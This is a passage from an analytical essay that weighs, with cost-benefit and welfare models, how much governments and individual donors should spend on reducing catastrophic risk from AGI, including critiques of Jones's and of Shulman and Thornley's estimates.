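The list of such risks can't be endless. If there were a hundred independent risks of global catastrophe, each with a 1% chance per decade, at least one catastrophe would happen in 63% of decades, and the chance of a century without any would be about one in 23,000. With only ten such risks, that chance would be 37%, so a century without a catastrophe wouldn't rule out a list of that length. History is also weak evidence about dangers from new technologies.

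The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck (2015) worked out in *Averting Catastrophes* what society should do when it faces several catastrophes at once. They measure the benefit of averting one by willingness to pay, the largest share of consumption society would permanently give up to eliminate the danger. They express the cost as a permanent tax on consumption. If there is only one catastrophe, society should avert it whenever willingness to pay exceeds the tax.

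In Martin and Pindyck's simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen later unless society averts them. Consumption is 1 today, and each catastrophe would halve later consumption, so both would cut it to a quarter. They score each period as −1 divided by consumption, so a given loss lowers the score more when people are already poor. If society does nothing, it scores −1 today and −4 later, for a total of −5.

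If averting one catastrophe were free, the score would be −1 − 2 = −3. Society could then give up 40% of its consumption in both periods before the score fell back to −5, so its willingness to pay for averting one is 40%. For averting both, it is 60%. This is less than the sum of the two separate figures, 80%, because people have less left after the first sacrifice, which makes every further cut more painful.

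Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each project passes on its own, since 40% is more than 35%. The scores for all the choices are:

| Choice | Consumption today | Consumption later | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Society would pay up to 40% of its consumption to avert one catastrophe and 60% to avert both. Once it has decided to avert the first, averting the second is worth the extra 20 percentage points, or a third of the consumption it would still have left (0.20 ÷ 0.60). The second project costs 35%, so society does best by averting one catastrophe and living with the other.

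Paying to avert the most serious risk first and then working down the list can be a mistake. In an example with three catastrophes, society would choose to avert the first if it could avert only one, but its best plan overall is to avert only the other two.

Martin and Pindyck also apply their method to seven real dangers, which don't include AI: a very deadly virus, climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. With the same scoring as above, the amounts society would pay to avert each danger alone add up to 46% of consumption, but it would pay only 34% to avert all seven. If people mind severe losses much more, averting bioterrorism is well worth the cost when considered alone, because society would pay 7.9% and the cost is 3%. It is still not worth the cost when considered alongside the other dangers. Martin and Pindyck stress that these numbers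 are rough, and some are other writers' subjective guesses.

The projects interfere with one another because all these costs are huge. Martin and Pindyck find that the ordinary rule of paying for each project whose benefit exceeds its cost works if projects are small compared with the economy and there aren't too many of them. The number matters because many small projects can add up to a large one. If society faced a long list of identical risks, and would pay up to 2% of its consumption to avert each one when the actual cost was 1.5%, it should stop after averting 17, having given up nearly 23% of its consumption.

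Their figures can also be used to estimate roughly how much greater a new project's benefits must be to justify funding it. Suppose society adopts the best combination of projects against the seven dangers, then considers a small extra one. If its benefits are valued as though society had done nothing about the other dangers, they must be about 1.5 times the cost, or nearly five times with the stronger dislike of severe losses. The minister is therefore right that AGI preparation needs a better return when there are many other risks, but that is no reason to reject it before estimating the return.

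The method can still run into Pascal's mugging when stakes are extreme. Under the scoring rule in the table, zero consumption is infinitely bad, so any chance of it, however small, would outweigh any finite cost. Martin and Pindyck avoid this by assuming that the most severe losses are rare enough for the totals to stay finite.

### Precautionary rules

People who distrust these sums sometimes prefer a rule of precaution, under which society guards against anything that might cause a disaster, even without good evidence about the odds. Under the strongest forms of the rule, such as the "one percent doctrine" in American counter-terrorism, people treat a 1% chance as if it were a certainty.

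The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's best-known objection to a strong precautionary rule is that precautions carry risks too, so the rule can forbid every option, including the precaution. A long ban on advanced AI might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also delay a vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic. Sunstein still sees a place for a narrower rule for potential catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate.

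That narrower rule draws on maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. If society doesn't prepare for AGI, the worst outcome is a catastrophe, and if it does, the worst outcome is the same catastrophe with the money spent as well. Because maximin ignores probabilities, a strict follower would refuse to pay for any preparation that might fail, even if it cut the risk from 1% to 0.01%.

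A less extreme approach is to set a maximum acceptable risk in advance. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, examined claims that a new particle collider in the United States was safe. The feared accident was a runaway reaction that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists calculated that the chance over the machine's ten-year life was below 1 in 50 million, and called this a safe and stringent limit. Kent replied that with six billion people alive, the limit still allowed an average of 120 deaths. He calculated that to match official policy on radiation hazards, the risk would have to be no more than about one in a quadrillion a year. (The 1 in 50 million was a ceiling, not an estimate, and theoretical arguments gave strong reasons to think that the accident couldn't happen at all.)

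By Kent's method, a 0.05% chance of killing even a tenth of the eight billion people now alive is equivalent to 400,000 deaths, which is hard to call negligible. But his standard is meant for deciding whether to do something that may create a danger, whereas preparing for AGI means spending money to reduce one. It would also be a disastrous rule for technology in general, because hardly anyone could prove that a new drug or machine had less than a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of causing a catastrophe. Kent doubted that people would agree on a single figure. He wanted them to debate acceptable limits well before any risky experiment, with the help of experts who had no stake in it.

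### Planning for the 10% date

Forecasters often give the year by which they think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. *AGI x-risk timelines*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that they should instead give the year by which the chance is 10%, and that people should treat that year as the deadline for being ready. The post compares AGI to an alien spacecraft with a 10% chance of landing within 10 to 15 years, and argues that nobody would wait for the chance to reach 50% before preparing.

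The choice of target date makes a big difference. On the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by the mid-2030s and a 50% chance by some years after 2050. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the gap between the 10% and 50% dates was 20 years for tasks and 79 years for occupations. If preparation is useless once AGI has arrived, a government that aims to be ready by the 50% date has an even chance of being too late, compared with a one-in-ten chance if it aims for the 10% date.

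However, there is nothing special about a 10% chance. A commenter objected that the post had treated a forecast of a more than 10% chance of AGI within 14 years as support for a 10% chance within ten. The post's author replied that the forecast came to 6% or 7% within ten years and that this would hardly change what they did. That is reasonable, but it means their actions didn't depend on the chance reaching 10%. The same author wanted 100 to 1,000 times as much money for the problem, and no forecast of when AGI will arrive can justify a figure like that.

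The rule also gives poor guidance to people with low estimates. If the chance of AGI stayed at Mathers' 0.5% per decade, the cumulative chance would take about two centuries to reach 10%, yet he thinks society should spend something now.

A better test is whether being ready a year sooner is worth the extra cost. Suppose finishing a plan one year earlier costs $100 million and would prevent $50 billion of harm if AGI arrived during that year. If the chance of arrival that year is 1%, finishing early is worth $500 million and society should hurry. Mathers' estimate implies a chance of only 0.05% a year, which reduces the value to $25 million, so society should wait. But if the plan would prevent $1 trillion of harm, finishing early is worth $500 million even on his estimate, which puts a 10% chance of AGI two centuries away.

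## What reducing the risk is worth

The harms in that last example, $50 billion and $1 trillion, were made-up round numbers. To use the test for a real decision, a government would need to know how much reducing the risk of catastrophe is worth. Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death when they decide whether to build a crash barrier or tighten a limit on pollution, and several economists and lawyers have applied the same prices to catastrophes.

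### The value of a statistical life

Economists estimate the value of saving a life from what people pay for a little extra safety, or from how much more they earn for dangerous work. Sunstein's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* gives a simple example. If workers who face an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each earn an extra $600 a year, then 10,000 of them together earn an extra $6 million, and on average one of them dies from that risk. The value of a statistical life is therefore $6 million. This is the total value that many people place on small reductions in risk that together save one life on average, and it doesn't measure what any particular person is worth.

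The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, applied this method to very large disasters in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. According to *The Big One* (Parson, 2007), Posner considered asteroids, climate change, bioterrorism and a runaway accident in a particle accelerator, and argued that all four deserved more attention. In a talk about the book, reported in the magazine *Reason*, he imagined a bioterrorist attack that kills 100 million Americans. At $7 million a life, the deaths cost $700 trillion. He added $300 trillion for pain and suffering, for a total of $1 quadrillion. The federal government was then spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack. By Posner's estimate, that research is worth its cost if it lowers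 the yearly chance of the attack by at least 1 in 500,000.

These prices can be arbitrary. According to Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, Posner priced human extinction at $600 trillion by counting only $50,000 a life and doubling the total to allow for future people. On these figures, the end of humanity would cost less than the deaths of 100 million Americans. Johnson, a law professor writing about attempts to stop the Large Hadron Collider in court, criticises Posner for inventing his inputs. But he also shows that if the loss of the Earth counts as infinite, raising its probability from zero to one in a trillion raises the price of the risk from nothing to infinity, which is Pascal's mugging again. A finite value of life avoids that problem, even if the value is debatable.

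### A $400 billion programme

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use the method to judge a package of US government spending to reduce the risks of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Relying mostly on Toby Ord's estimates, they put the combined risk at 17% over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade if it stays constant. Ord's figure for AI alone is 10% over the century, or about 1% per decade if spread evenly. That matches the higher of the two estimates of catastrophe from early AGI above, although an even spread is as questionable here as it was for Mathers.

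The package would cost $319.6 billion over ten years, which Shulman and Thornley describe as "less than $400 billion". About $300 billion would go to defences against pandemics, and up to $10 billion to research on AI safety and governance.

They calculate the benefit in five steps:

1. The package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points.
2. A catastrophe would kill at least five billion of a world population below nine billion, so each American's chance of dying falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
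3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
4. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. The government pays at the start of the decade, but the benefit comes at the end. With a discount rate of 7% a year, $1.27 trillion in ten years' time is worth $646 billion today.

The package passes the cost-benefit test because its $646 billion benefit exceeds its $400 billion cost. Most of these assumptions are cautious. Shulman and Thornley use the lowest official value of life and the highest official discount rate, and they leave out everyone who isn't American. They calculate that about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, so the package would pass even if nobody cared about future generations. They consider 0.5 percentage points a better estimate of how much the package would lower the risk. With that figure, a value of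 $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

The first step is the weak point. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what is known about this one, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar and say it seems plausible. It may be, but they haven't measured it, and they admit that a full defence would take more space than they have. One in a thousand is 0.1 percentage points, about a twentieth of the total risk they started with, and 0.5 points is more than a quarter. On their cautious assumptions, a $400 billion package must lower the risk by about 0.06 points to be worthwhile, so an estimate of 0.1 leaves little room for error.

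The result also depends on the dollar value placed on a year of healthy life. US health researchers often use a threshold of $50,000 when judging treatments. Shulman and Thornley object that this figure has no principled basis and that nobody has updated it for inflation since the mid-1990s. At $100,000 a year, they find that the 0.1-point reduction in risk is worth $412 billion, which only just covers the cost. At $50,000, the benefit would be half that and less than the cost of the whole package, though parts of the package might still be worth funding.

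Shulman and Thornley avoid the argument that extinction would prevent vast numbers of future people from living. They think a government that took it seriously would have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for projects such as sealed underground colonies, even if these reduced the risk only by a tiny amount, and that voters would vote it out of office. Cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem because it starts from what people are willing to pay for their own safety.

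### What $10 billion would have to achieve

The package could pass a cost-benefit test even if its AI part were useless. AI gets about 3% of the money, and Shulman and Thornley argue that the pandemic defences would pay for themselves just by preventing pandemics like Covid-19. They don't test the AI part separately, but it is easy to do so from their figures.

If a fall of 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, a programme that costs $10 billion breaks even when it lowers the risk by:

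0.1 × (10 ÷ 646) = about 0.0015 percentage points

That is one chance in 65,000 of preventing a catastrophe. The programme would cost each American about $30 in total and reduce each person's chance of dying in a catastrophe during the decade by about 1 in 116,000.

This break-even figure doesn't depend on how likely AGI is, but the likelihood matters for judging whether the programme could lower the risk that much. If the risk is 1%, the programme has to remove about 0.15% of it to break even. If the risk is 0.05%, as on Mathers' estimate of early AGI, it has to remove about 3%.

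Other ways of valuing the lives give different thresholds. These are again calculations from the published prices, and all of them assume that the catastrophe kills five-ninths of the population:

| Value placed on lives | Fall needed for $10 billion (percentage points) | Share of a 1% risk | Share of a 0.05% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11.8 million per American, 3% discount rate | 0.0006 | 0.06% | 1.2% |
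| $7 million per American, 7% discount rate | 0.0015 | 0.15% | 3% |
| $50,000 per year of American life, 7% discount rate | 0.005 | 0.5% | 10% |
| Posner's $50,000 per life, for all five billion deaths, 7% discount rate | 0.008 | 0.8% | 16% |

Someone who doubts the prices can therefore raise the threshold about fivefold from Shulman and Thornley's cautious case. Martin and Pindyck's point about competing catastrophes also raises it. Using the rough multipliers in the previous section, $10 billion would need to lower the risk by 0.0023 to 0.0075 percentage points instead of 0.0015.

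At a 1% risk, all of these thresholds look low, because a programme that couldn't remove even a hundredth of the danger would be a poor one. At 0.05%, the answer is less obvious. Ten billion dollars might well remove 3% of the risk, but someone who thinks nobody can usefully study AGI before it exists has no reason to believe it would.

Grilo's estimate of a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction is too low to justify a budget like this. Removing that risk entirely would save 33 American lives on average, worth about $117 million at Shulman and Thornley's cautious prices. He could consistently support spending a few million dollars on research if it removed a few per cent of the risk.

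These figures apply to one country that counts only the benefits to its own citizens. Shulman and Thornley point out that a $1 trillion project that lowered the risk by 0.1 points would be too expensive for the US alone on the cautious assumptions, but could be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost. A donor who can save lives cheaply elsewhere faces a far higher threshold than any government in the table.

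### Jones's model

Shulman and Thornley ask whether a given package is worth buying. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how much of its income a society should spend on reducing the risk.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, compares the risk from AI to Covid-19, which threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of people. The US gave up about 4% of GDP to limit the deaths. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large as the risk from Covid-19, so Jones suggests a comparable effort could make sense. He also calculates that, at $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

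Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. In his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, adds that Covid was plainly killing people and the costs of limiting it were well defined, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. People who stayed at home in 2020 knew roughly how that would help, so this difference seems to me a good reason to treat the comparison only as an illustration.

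In the model, a typical person has income y and divides it between consumption c and spending on safety x. A single extinction risk, δ(x), comes due at the end of a period of about ten years, and it is lower when people spend more. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the benefit of consumption now, V is the value of the rest of the person's life if they survive, and β reduces that value because it lies in the future. The best choice satisfies the first-order condition

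u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is what a person loses by consuming one dollar less. The right side is what they gain by spending that dollar on safety, which is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the life they might keep. People should keep spending on safety until the two sides are equal.

Jones rearranges this condition into a rule of thumb:

safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

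Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests an effectiveness of at least 0.01, a risk of 1%, and a value of life equal to 180 years of consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000). Multiplying these three numbers gives 1.8%.

For his main results, he replaces the fixed effectiveness with a curve. In the baseline, the risk without any spending is 1%. Half of it is beyond anyone's power to remove, and spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. With n standing for total spending, measured in years of GDP, this amounts to

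remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)ⁿ

The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share is 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and 23.2% if it is 2%. If no amount of spending can remove more than a fifth of the risk, the share falls to 5.9%. These figures exclude future generations. When Jones counts future people equal in number to the present population, the share rises to 29.5%.

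### When the best budget is zero

In Jones's model, it is best to spend nothing if even the first dollar is worth less than a dollar. He gives an approximate test. Spending should be zero if

share of the removable risk that one year's GDP removes × number of years × willingness to pay < 1

Willingness to pay is how much removing all of the removable risk would be worth to a person, in years of income. In the baseline it is 0.6, so the test gives ½ × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and some spending is worthwhile. If the risk is 0.05%, willingness to pay is 0.03, so the test gives 0.15, and the best budget is zero.

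With everything else at the baseline, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 0.33% by the approximate test, or about 0.24% by the exact version of the model. Both thresholds are several times the risk that follows from Mathers' estimate. So although Jones's paper is known mainly for its enormous budgets, a reader could take it as evidence that society should spend nothing if Mathers is right about the odds.

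Jones's inputs are uncertain, so he runs ten million simulations with values drawn at random. The initial risk, for example, can be anything from 0% to 2%, and the share of it that spending can remove can be anything from none to all. The best budget averages 8.1% of GDP a year across the simulations. It is at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them and zero in 33%.

Averaging the best budgets for different worlds doesn't give the best single budget, so 8.1% isn't the right budget for a government that doesn't know which simulation it lives in. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0% or 2%, with everything else at the baseline. The best budgets for those two worlds are nothing and 23.2% of GDP, which average 11.6%. But a government that has to choose before it knows the risk should plan for the average risk of 1%, for which the best budget is 15.8%. Averaging the budgets can also give too high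 a figure. If the risk is equally likely to be 0% or 0.4%, the two best budgets average about 3% of GDP, but the best single choice is to spend nothing, because the average risk of 0.2% is below the dividing line.

### Why the 15.8% looks too high

A more basic problem with Jones's headline figure is that, by his own numbers, the programme would cost more than removing the whole risk is worth. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, and he values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000. The programme would only reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life.

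The likely cause is a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. Jones treats income in the model as ten years of GDP when he calculates how much the spending achieves. But he measures the value of life in single years of consumption, as if the person gave up 15.8% of one year's income instead of ten years' income. The cost therefore looks ten times too small.

If the model charged for all ten years of spending, the "number of years" would drop out of the test for zero spending. The baseline would then give ½ × 0.6 = 0.3, which is below 1, so the best budget would be zero even with a 1% risk. The risk above which spending is worthwhile would rise from between 0.24% and 0.33% to between 2.4% and 3.3%. The simulations share the problem, so 8.1% is too high as well. Spending would still be worthwhile in some of them. For example, if the risk were 2%, people could remove 80% of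 it, and a year's GDP would remove 90% of that removable part, a large budget would be justified even with the full cost counted.

So the paper is weak evidence for spending several per cent of GDP. I don't think it is good evidence for spending nothing either, because both results depend on the shape of the curve.

### What the first dollars do

Ten billion dollars is about 1/2,900 of a year's US GDP. On Jones's baseline curve, spending that much removes about 0.012% of the risk. To break even on Shulman and Thornley's cautious prices, it has to remove 0.15% of the risk if the risk is 1%, or 3% if the risk is 0.05%. It falls short by a factor of about 13 in the first case and about 260 in the second.

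Jones chose his baseline by asking what spending a whole year's GDP on AI safety would achieve. That would be nearly $30 trillion in the US alone, and nobody can have much idea what it would do. His curve then assumes that returns diminish only slowly, so that the first $10 billion achieves just twice as much as another $10 billion would after society had already spent a whole year's GDP. Returns to research usually fall much faster, because the first few billion dollars pay for the best researchers and the most obvious experiments, and a programme a thousand times as large would soon have to hire people with no aptitude for the subject.

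Suppose instead that the first $1 billion achieves nothing, that each tenfold increase after that removes an equal share of the original risk, and that spending a year's GDP ($30 trillion) still removes a quarter of the risk, as in Jones's baseline. Then the first $10 billion removes about 5.6% of the risk, which is enough to break even in the 0.05% case. This curve is invented, and a pessimist could easily draw one on which the first $10 billion achieves nothing. But it gives the same risk reduction as Jones's baseline for $30 trillion, and more than 400 times as much for the first $10 billion.

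Jones's own rule of thumb has the same effect. It assumes that a 1% increase in spending always lowers the risk by 0.01%, however much society already spends, so going from $1 billion to $2 billion helps as much as going from $1 trillion to $2 trillion. With a risk of 0.05%, the rule gives 0.09% of GDP, or about $26 billion a year. Counting the cost of all ten years of spending lowers that to about $2.6 billion a year. With a risk of 1%, the corrected figure is about $52 billion a year. His full model with the same correction gives zero at both levels of risk.

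The choice of price for a life changes the break-even point by a factor of about 13 across the table. The choice of curve matters far more. People who accept every step of Shulman and Thornley's method and people who get a budget of zero from Jones's model may agree about the odds and the value of life but disagree about whether a small programme can do anything useful.

### The price of a complete cure

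Other economists have produced even larger estimates than Jones. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) estimate what share of their consumption people would give up, every year, forever, to guarantee that AI able to do all economically valuable work turns out well. People would give up 87.5% to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They would give up at least 10% even if the chance of immediate extinction were 1%, with another 1% chance that AI turns against human interests later. Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal".

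Those figures are the value of removing all the risk. A patient might pay nearly everything they own for a guaranteed cure and still be right to refuse an expensive treatment that rarely works. Growiec and Prettner don't estimate how much spending would reduce the risk, so their figures can't justify any particular budget.

The stakes are also larger than in the other calculations, because Growiec and Prettner compare extinction with a future in which safe AI makes the economy grow by as much as 40% a year. People who die would lose great wealth as well as their lives. If expected growth is slower, reducing the risk is worth less.

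They present the at-least-10% result as following even from Yann LeCun's very low estimate. But the two 1% chances add up to about 2%, which is the risk only after AI has taken over society's main decisions. Their own illustration of LeCun's view gives such a takeover a 0.5% chance, so the overall risk is 0.01%. Scaling their calculation to that risk gives less than 0.1% of consumption at the low end of their range. That would still be billions of dollars a year in the US, but again only for removing the risk completely.

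### Costs and doubts outside the models

Lashkari praised Jones for tackling an important question with so little data, but doubted several of the inputs, including the probability of catastrophe. Jones cites the survey by Grace and colleagues to show that experts take the risk seriously. Lashkari notes that, besides the effects of wording, answers may depend on which dangers come easily to mind. He also quotes critics who say the survey reflects the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction. These are fair objections to using 5% or 10%. They matter less to someone who starts from Mathers' 0.5% chance of early AGI, though the chance that AGI then leads to catastrophe still comes from the same kind of survey.

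Lashkari also asks whether society should settle on a single probability. It could take a range of plausible ones and choose the policy that does best under the worst of them. This usually favours more spending when the size of the danger is uncertain, but it has the same problem as maximin when it is unclear whether the spending works. In a lecture on extinction risk published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the economist and minister Andrew Leigh argued that such uncertainty makes expected values harder to use, but that without cost-benefit analysis governments would lack a disciplined way to think about the size of the loss. A break-even figure is useful here because a government can use it to see what it would have to believe to justify the spending.

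Adding up individual lives may also understate the loss from extinction. Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people may accept risks to themselves that they wouldn't accept for humanity as a whole, since a person who dies can leave children behind. If so, wages for dangerous jobs understate what people would pay to prevent extinction, though no one has a good way to measure by how much.

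Lashkari's most practical objection is that safety spending may also change how AI develops. Jones assumes that AI arrives anyway and that society pays only to make it safer. But Lashkari points out that most of the measures that Bengio and others proposed in 2024 would also affect AI's development. If a measure delays AI, people wait longer for the medicines and income it would bring, and that loss counts against the measure. In earlier work, Jones found that people might rationally accept quite a large one-time risk from AI if it also greatly reduced deaths from other causes.

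The cost of delaying AI is probably small enough to ignore for $10 billion of research and testing, but it could be most of the cost of a pause. If slowing AI down cost Americans just 1% of one year's GDP, or about $290 billion, it would have to lower the risk by about 0.045 percentage points to break even. That would mean removing less than a twentieth of the risk if it starts at 1%, but 90% of it if it starts at 0.05%.

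## Why society and an individual can reach different answers

Spending ten billion dollars on AI research and testing can be worthwhile for the United States even if it removes only a small part of the risk. Mathers thinks society should pay for some preparation, but he gives his own money to animal welfare. This can look inconsistent, because if society spends too little on a problem, the next dollar should do a lot of good, whoever gives it. So it seems that either Mathers should give some money to AGI preparation himself or the government shouldn't fund it.

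But two problems can both be short of money, and a dollar can do a lot of good on one and far more on the other. A donor who cares about both still has to choose where to give.

### Two tests

A government that follows cost-benefit analysis may fund every project that is worth more than it costs. It can repair a bridge, vaccinate children and study AI in the same year without asking which is best, as long as the total isn't so large that the projects compete for the same resources. A donor with $1,000 who wants to do as much good as possible has to find the best project, so one that returns $3 of benefit for every dollar is the wrong choice if another returns $50.

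A commenter on the forum version of Shulman and Thornley's paper thought it made a good case about which policies people should ask governments to adopt, but gave little guidance on which causes an impartial individual should work on. Critics of effective altruism often read its advice to individuals as a plan for everybody. The commenter thought the movement was partly to blame, because its members don't clearly separate the two questions.

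In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022), the AI forecaster Eli Lifland likes the argument that the US should spend more to protect its own citizens. But he says that people deciding where to put their own time and money should compare AI with the best opportunities anywhere in the world, not use the US government's price for an American life as their standard.

American regulators will support a safety measure that costs $7 million for each life it saves. Lifland gives $4,500 as the cost of saving a life through the charities recommended by GiveWell, an organisation that looks for the most cost-effective ways to help people. Most of these charities work in poor countries, for example by handing out bed nets against malaria. Lifland's figure dates from 2022 and is rounded to $5,000 here, which makes the regulators' figure 1,400 times as high.

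A world government that valued everyone equally would also pay for bed nets before AI research. As it spent more, the cheapest ways of saving lives would run out, and it could then move on to AI research. An actual government that took $10 billion from bed nets to spend on AI might well cause more deaths than it prevented. Paying for preparation is much easier to defend if the money comes from taxes or from ordinary spending, which rarely saves lives for as little as $5,000 each.

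### The cost of saving a life

Shulman and Thornley's figures for the US also imply a cost per life saved worldwide. If a catastrophe would kill five billion people and their $400 billion package lowers its risk by 0.1 percentage points, the package saves five million lives on average, at $80,000 each. With their preferred estimate of 0.5 points, the cost falls to $16,000.

In a later discussion on the forum, Thornley gave a lower figure of about $9,000 per life saved, based on the more optimistic of their calculations. He probably assumed that the catastrophe would kill everyone, since $400 billion divided by 0.5% of nine billion people is about $8,900. He said the same $9,000 would save about two people if spent on malaria prevention, so malaria prevention saves more lives for the money even on these favourable assumptions. He concluded that global health and animal welfare are better ways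 to improve the world if people who don't exist yet have no moral weight.

This is consistent with the paper. The cautious version of the package costs $2.2 million per American life saved, which is low by the standards of American regulation but high for a donor who doesn't mind which country the survivors live in.

Most of that package pays for defences against pandemics, so it says little about AI in particular. For a $10 billion AI programme, the donor's break-even point takes two steps:

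1. At $5,000 a life, $10 billion would save two million people.
2. To save two million people on average from a catastrophe that would kill five billion, the programme has to lower its probability by 2 million ÷ 5 billion, or 0.04 percentage points.

The US as a whole breaks even at about 0.0015 points, so the programme would have to work about 26 times as well for the donor to break even. The table compares several possible results for the same $10 billion.

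| Fall in risk (percentage points) | Cost per life worldwide | Share of a 1% risk | Share of a 0.05% risk | Worth the cost to the US? | Better than a $5,000 charity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $200,000 | 0.1% | 2% | No | No |
| 0.0015 | about $130,000 | 0.15% | 3% | Breaks even | No |
| 0.01 | $20,000 | 1% | 20% | Yes | No |
| 0.04 | $5,000 | 4% | 80% | Yes | Equal |
| 0.1 | $2,000 | 10% | More than the whole risk | Yes | Yes |

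If the programme lowers the risk by between 0.0015 and 0.04 percentage points, society should pay for it but the donor should give elsewhere. If the risk is 1%, that means removing between 0.15% and 4% of it. If the risk is 0.05%, as it is on Mathers' estimate of early AGI, it means removing between 3% and 80%. Hardly anyone expects $10 billion to remove 80% of the risk. So on his estimate, even when a programme is useful enough for society to fund, a donor will almost always do more good by giving to a good charity.

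On the invented curve from the discussion of Jones's model, the first $10 billion removes about 5.6% of the risk. If the risk is 1%, that spending saves lives for about $3,600 each, which is slightly better than the charity. If the risk is 0.05%, it saves them for about $71,000 each. Two donors could agree about what AI research achieves and still give to different causes because one thinks early AGI is 20 times as likely as the other does.

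The donor's threshold assumes that a life saved in ten years is worth as much as one saved today. Discounting at 7% a year, as Shulman and Thornley do for the government, would nearly double the threshold to 0.08 points. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people, the threshold would instead fall to 0.025 points. Either change would still leave a large gap between the donor's threshold and the government's.

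### The next dollar

A donor's money pays for whatever a $10 billion programme would fund next, which may be much better or much worse than the programme's average project.

One commenter on Lifland's post guessed that the first $1 billion spent on reducing extinction risks is very cost-effective. But the world will probably spend at least tens of billions on them over the next few decades. A donation now adds to that larger total, and the commenter thought returns at that scale were perhaps 10 to 100 times lower. Lifland wasn't sure that AI fits this pattern. The field is young enough that there may be no obvious easy wins, and he thought it unclear whether past work, apart from recruiting and training people, had done more good than harm.

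Shulman and Thornley also say returns can fall because precautions can make each other less useful. In an invented example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then destroys humanity's future, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of an outbreak, and a system that checks waste water for new germs would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes that destructive. Whichever comes first lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points. The other then lowers it by only 0.25, because less risk is left to remove.

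A donor who arrives after a government has paid for one of these gets half as much for the same money. But if governments are doing almost nothing, an early donor may find something much better than the average project in a large programme. The donor's answer can therefore change from year to year depending on what others fund, so an estimate of the average return isn't enough to decide it.

Ord made a related criticism of Shulman and Thornley's case for government spending. In their cautious calculation, the $400 billion package is worth only 1.6 times its cost, so if some parts are much better than others, the weaker parts probably cost more than they are worth. A government that compared costs and benefits properly would then buy a smaller package. Thornley answered that they had chosen cautious figures throughout, and that with more reasonable ones each part might well be worth its cost.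 They disagree about the size of the budget, but even a smaller package would support the claim that society should spend something.

### Who pays for a public good

Economists call something a public good if people can benefit from it without paying and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. A lower risk of global catastrophe is one of the purest examples, because nobody can limit it to the people who paid for it.

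Suppose spending $10 billion lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points. A $10,000 gift that is equally effective per dollar would lower it by one in ten billion. If a life is valued at $7 million, the donor's own extra safety is worth less than a twentieth of a cent. The extra safety of all Americans together is worth about $128,000, or $65,000 after discounting. A selfish person would not make this gift but might well vote for a tax that made everybody contribute.

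Shulman and Thornley write that a safer world is in many people's self-interest, but "working for a safer world is in few people's self-interest". They add that politicians and regulators have little reason to push for it either. GiveWell makes a similar point on its blog about global catastrophic risks in general. The benefits to people alive today are spread so widely that no group has a strong reason to campaign for them, and future generations can't hold anyone accountable.

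This explains why markets and self-interested people spend too little, but not why an altruist should give elsewhere, because an altruist counts the whole $128,000. GiveWell treats the lack of a constituency as a reason for philanthropists to take an interest, since they can wait a long time for results. An altruist therefore has reason to give elsewhere only if something else does more good.

Some people fall between the selfish taxpayer and the perfect altruist. They will pay their share for a moral cause if enough others do, but they won't pay alone. They can vote for a $30 tax to fund AI safety and still refuse to donate $30 without contradicting themselves, because the tax raises $10 billion and the donation raises only $30.

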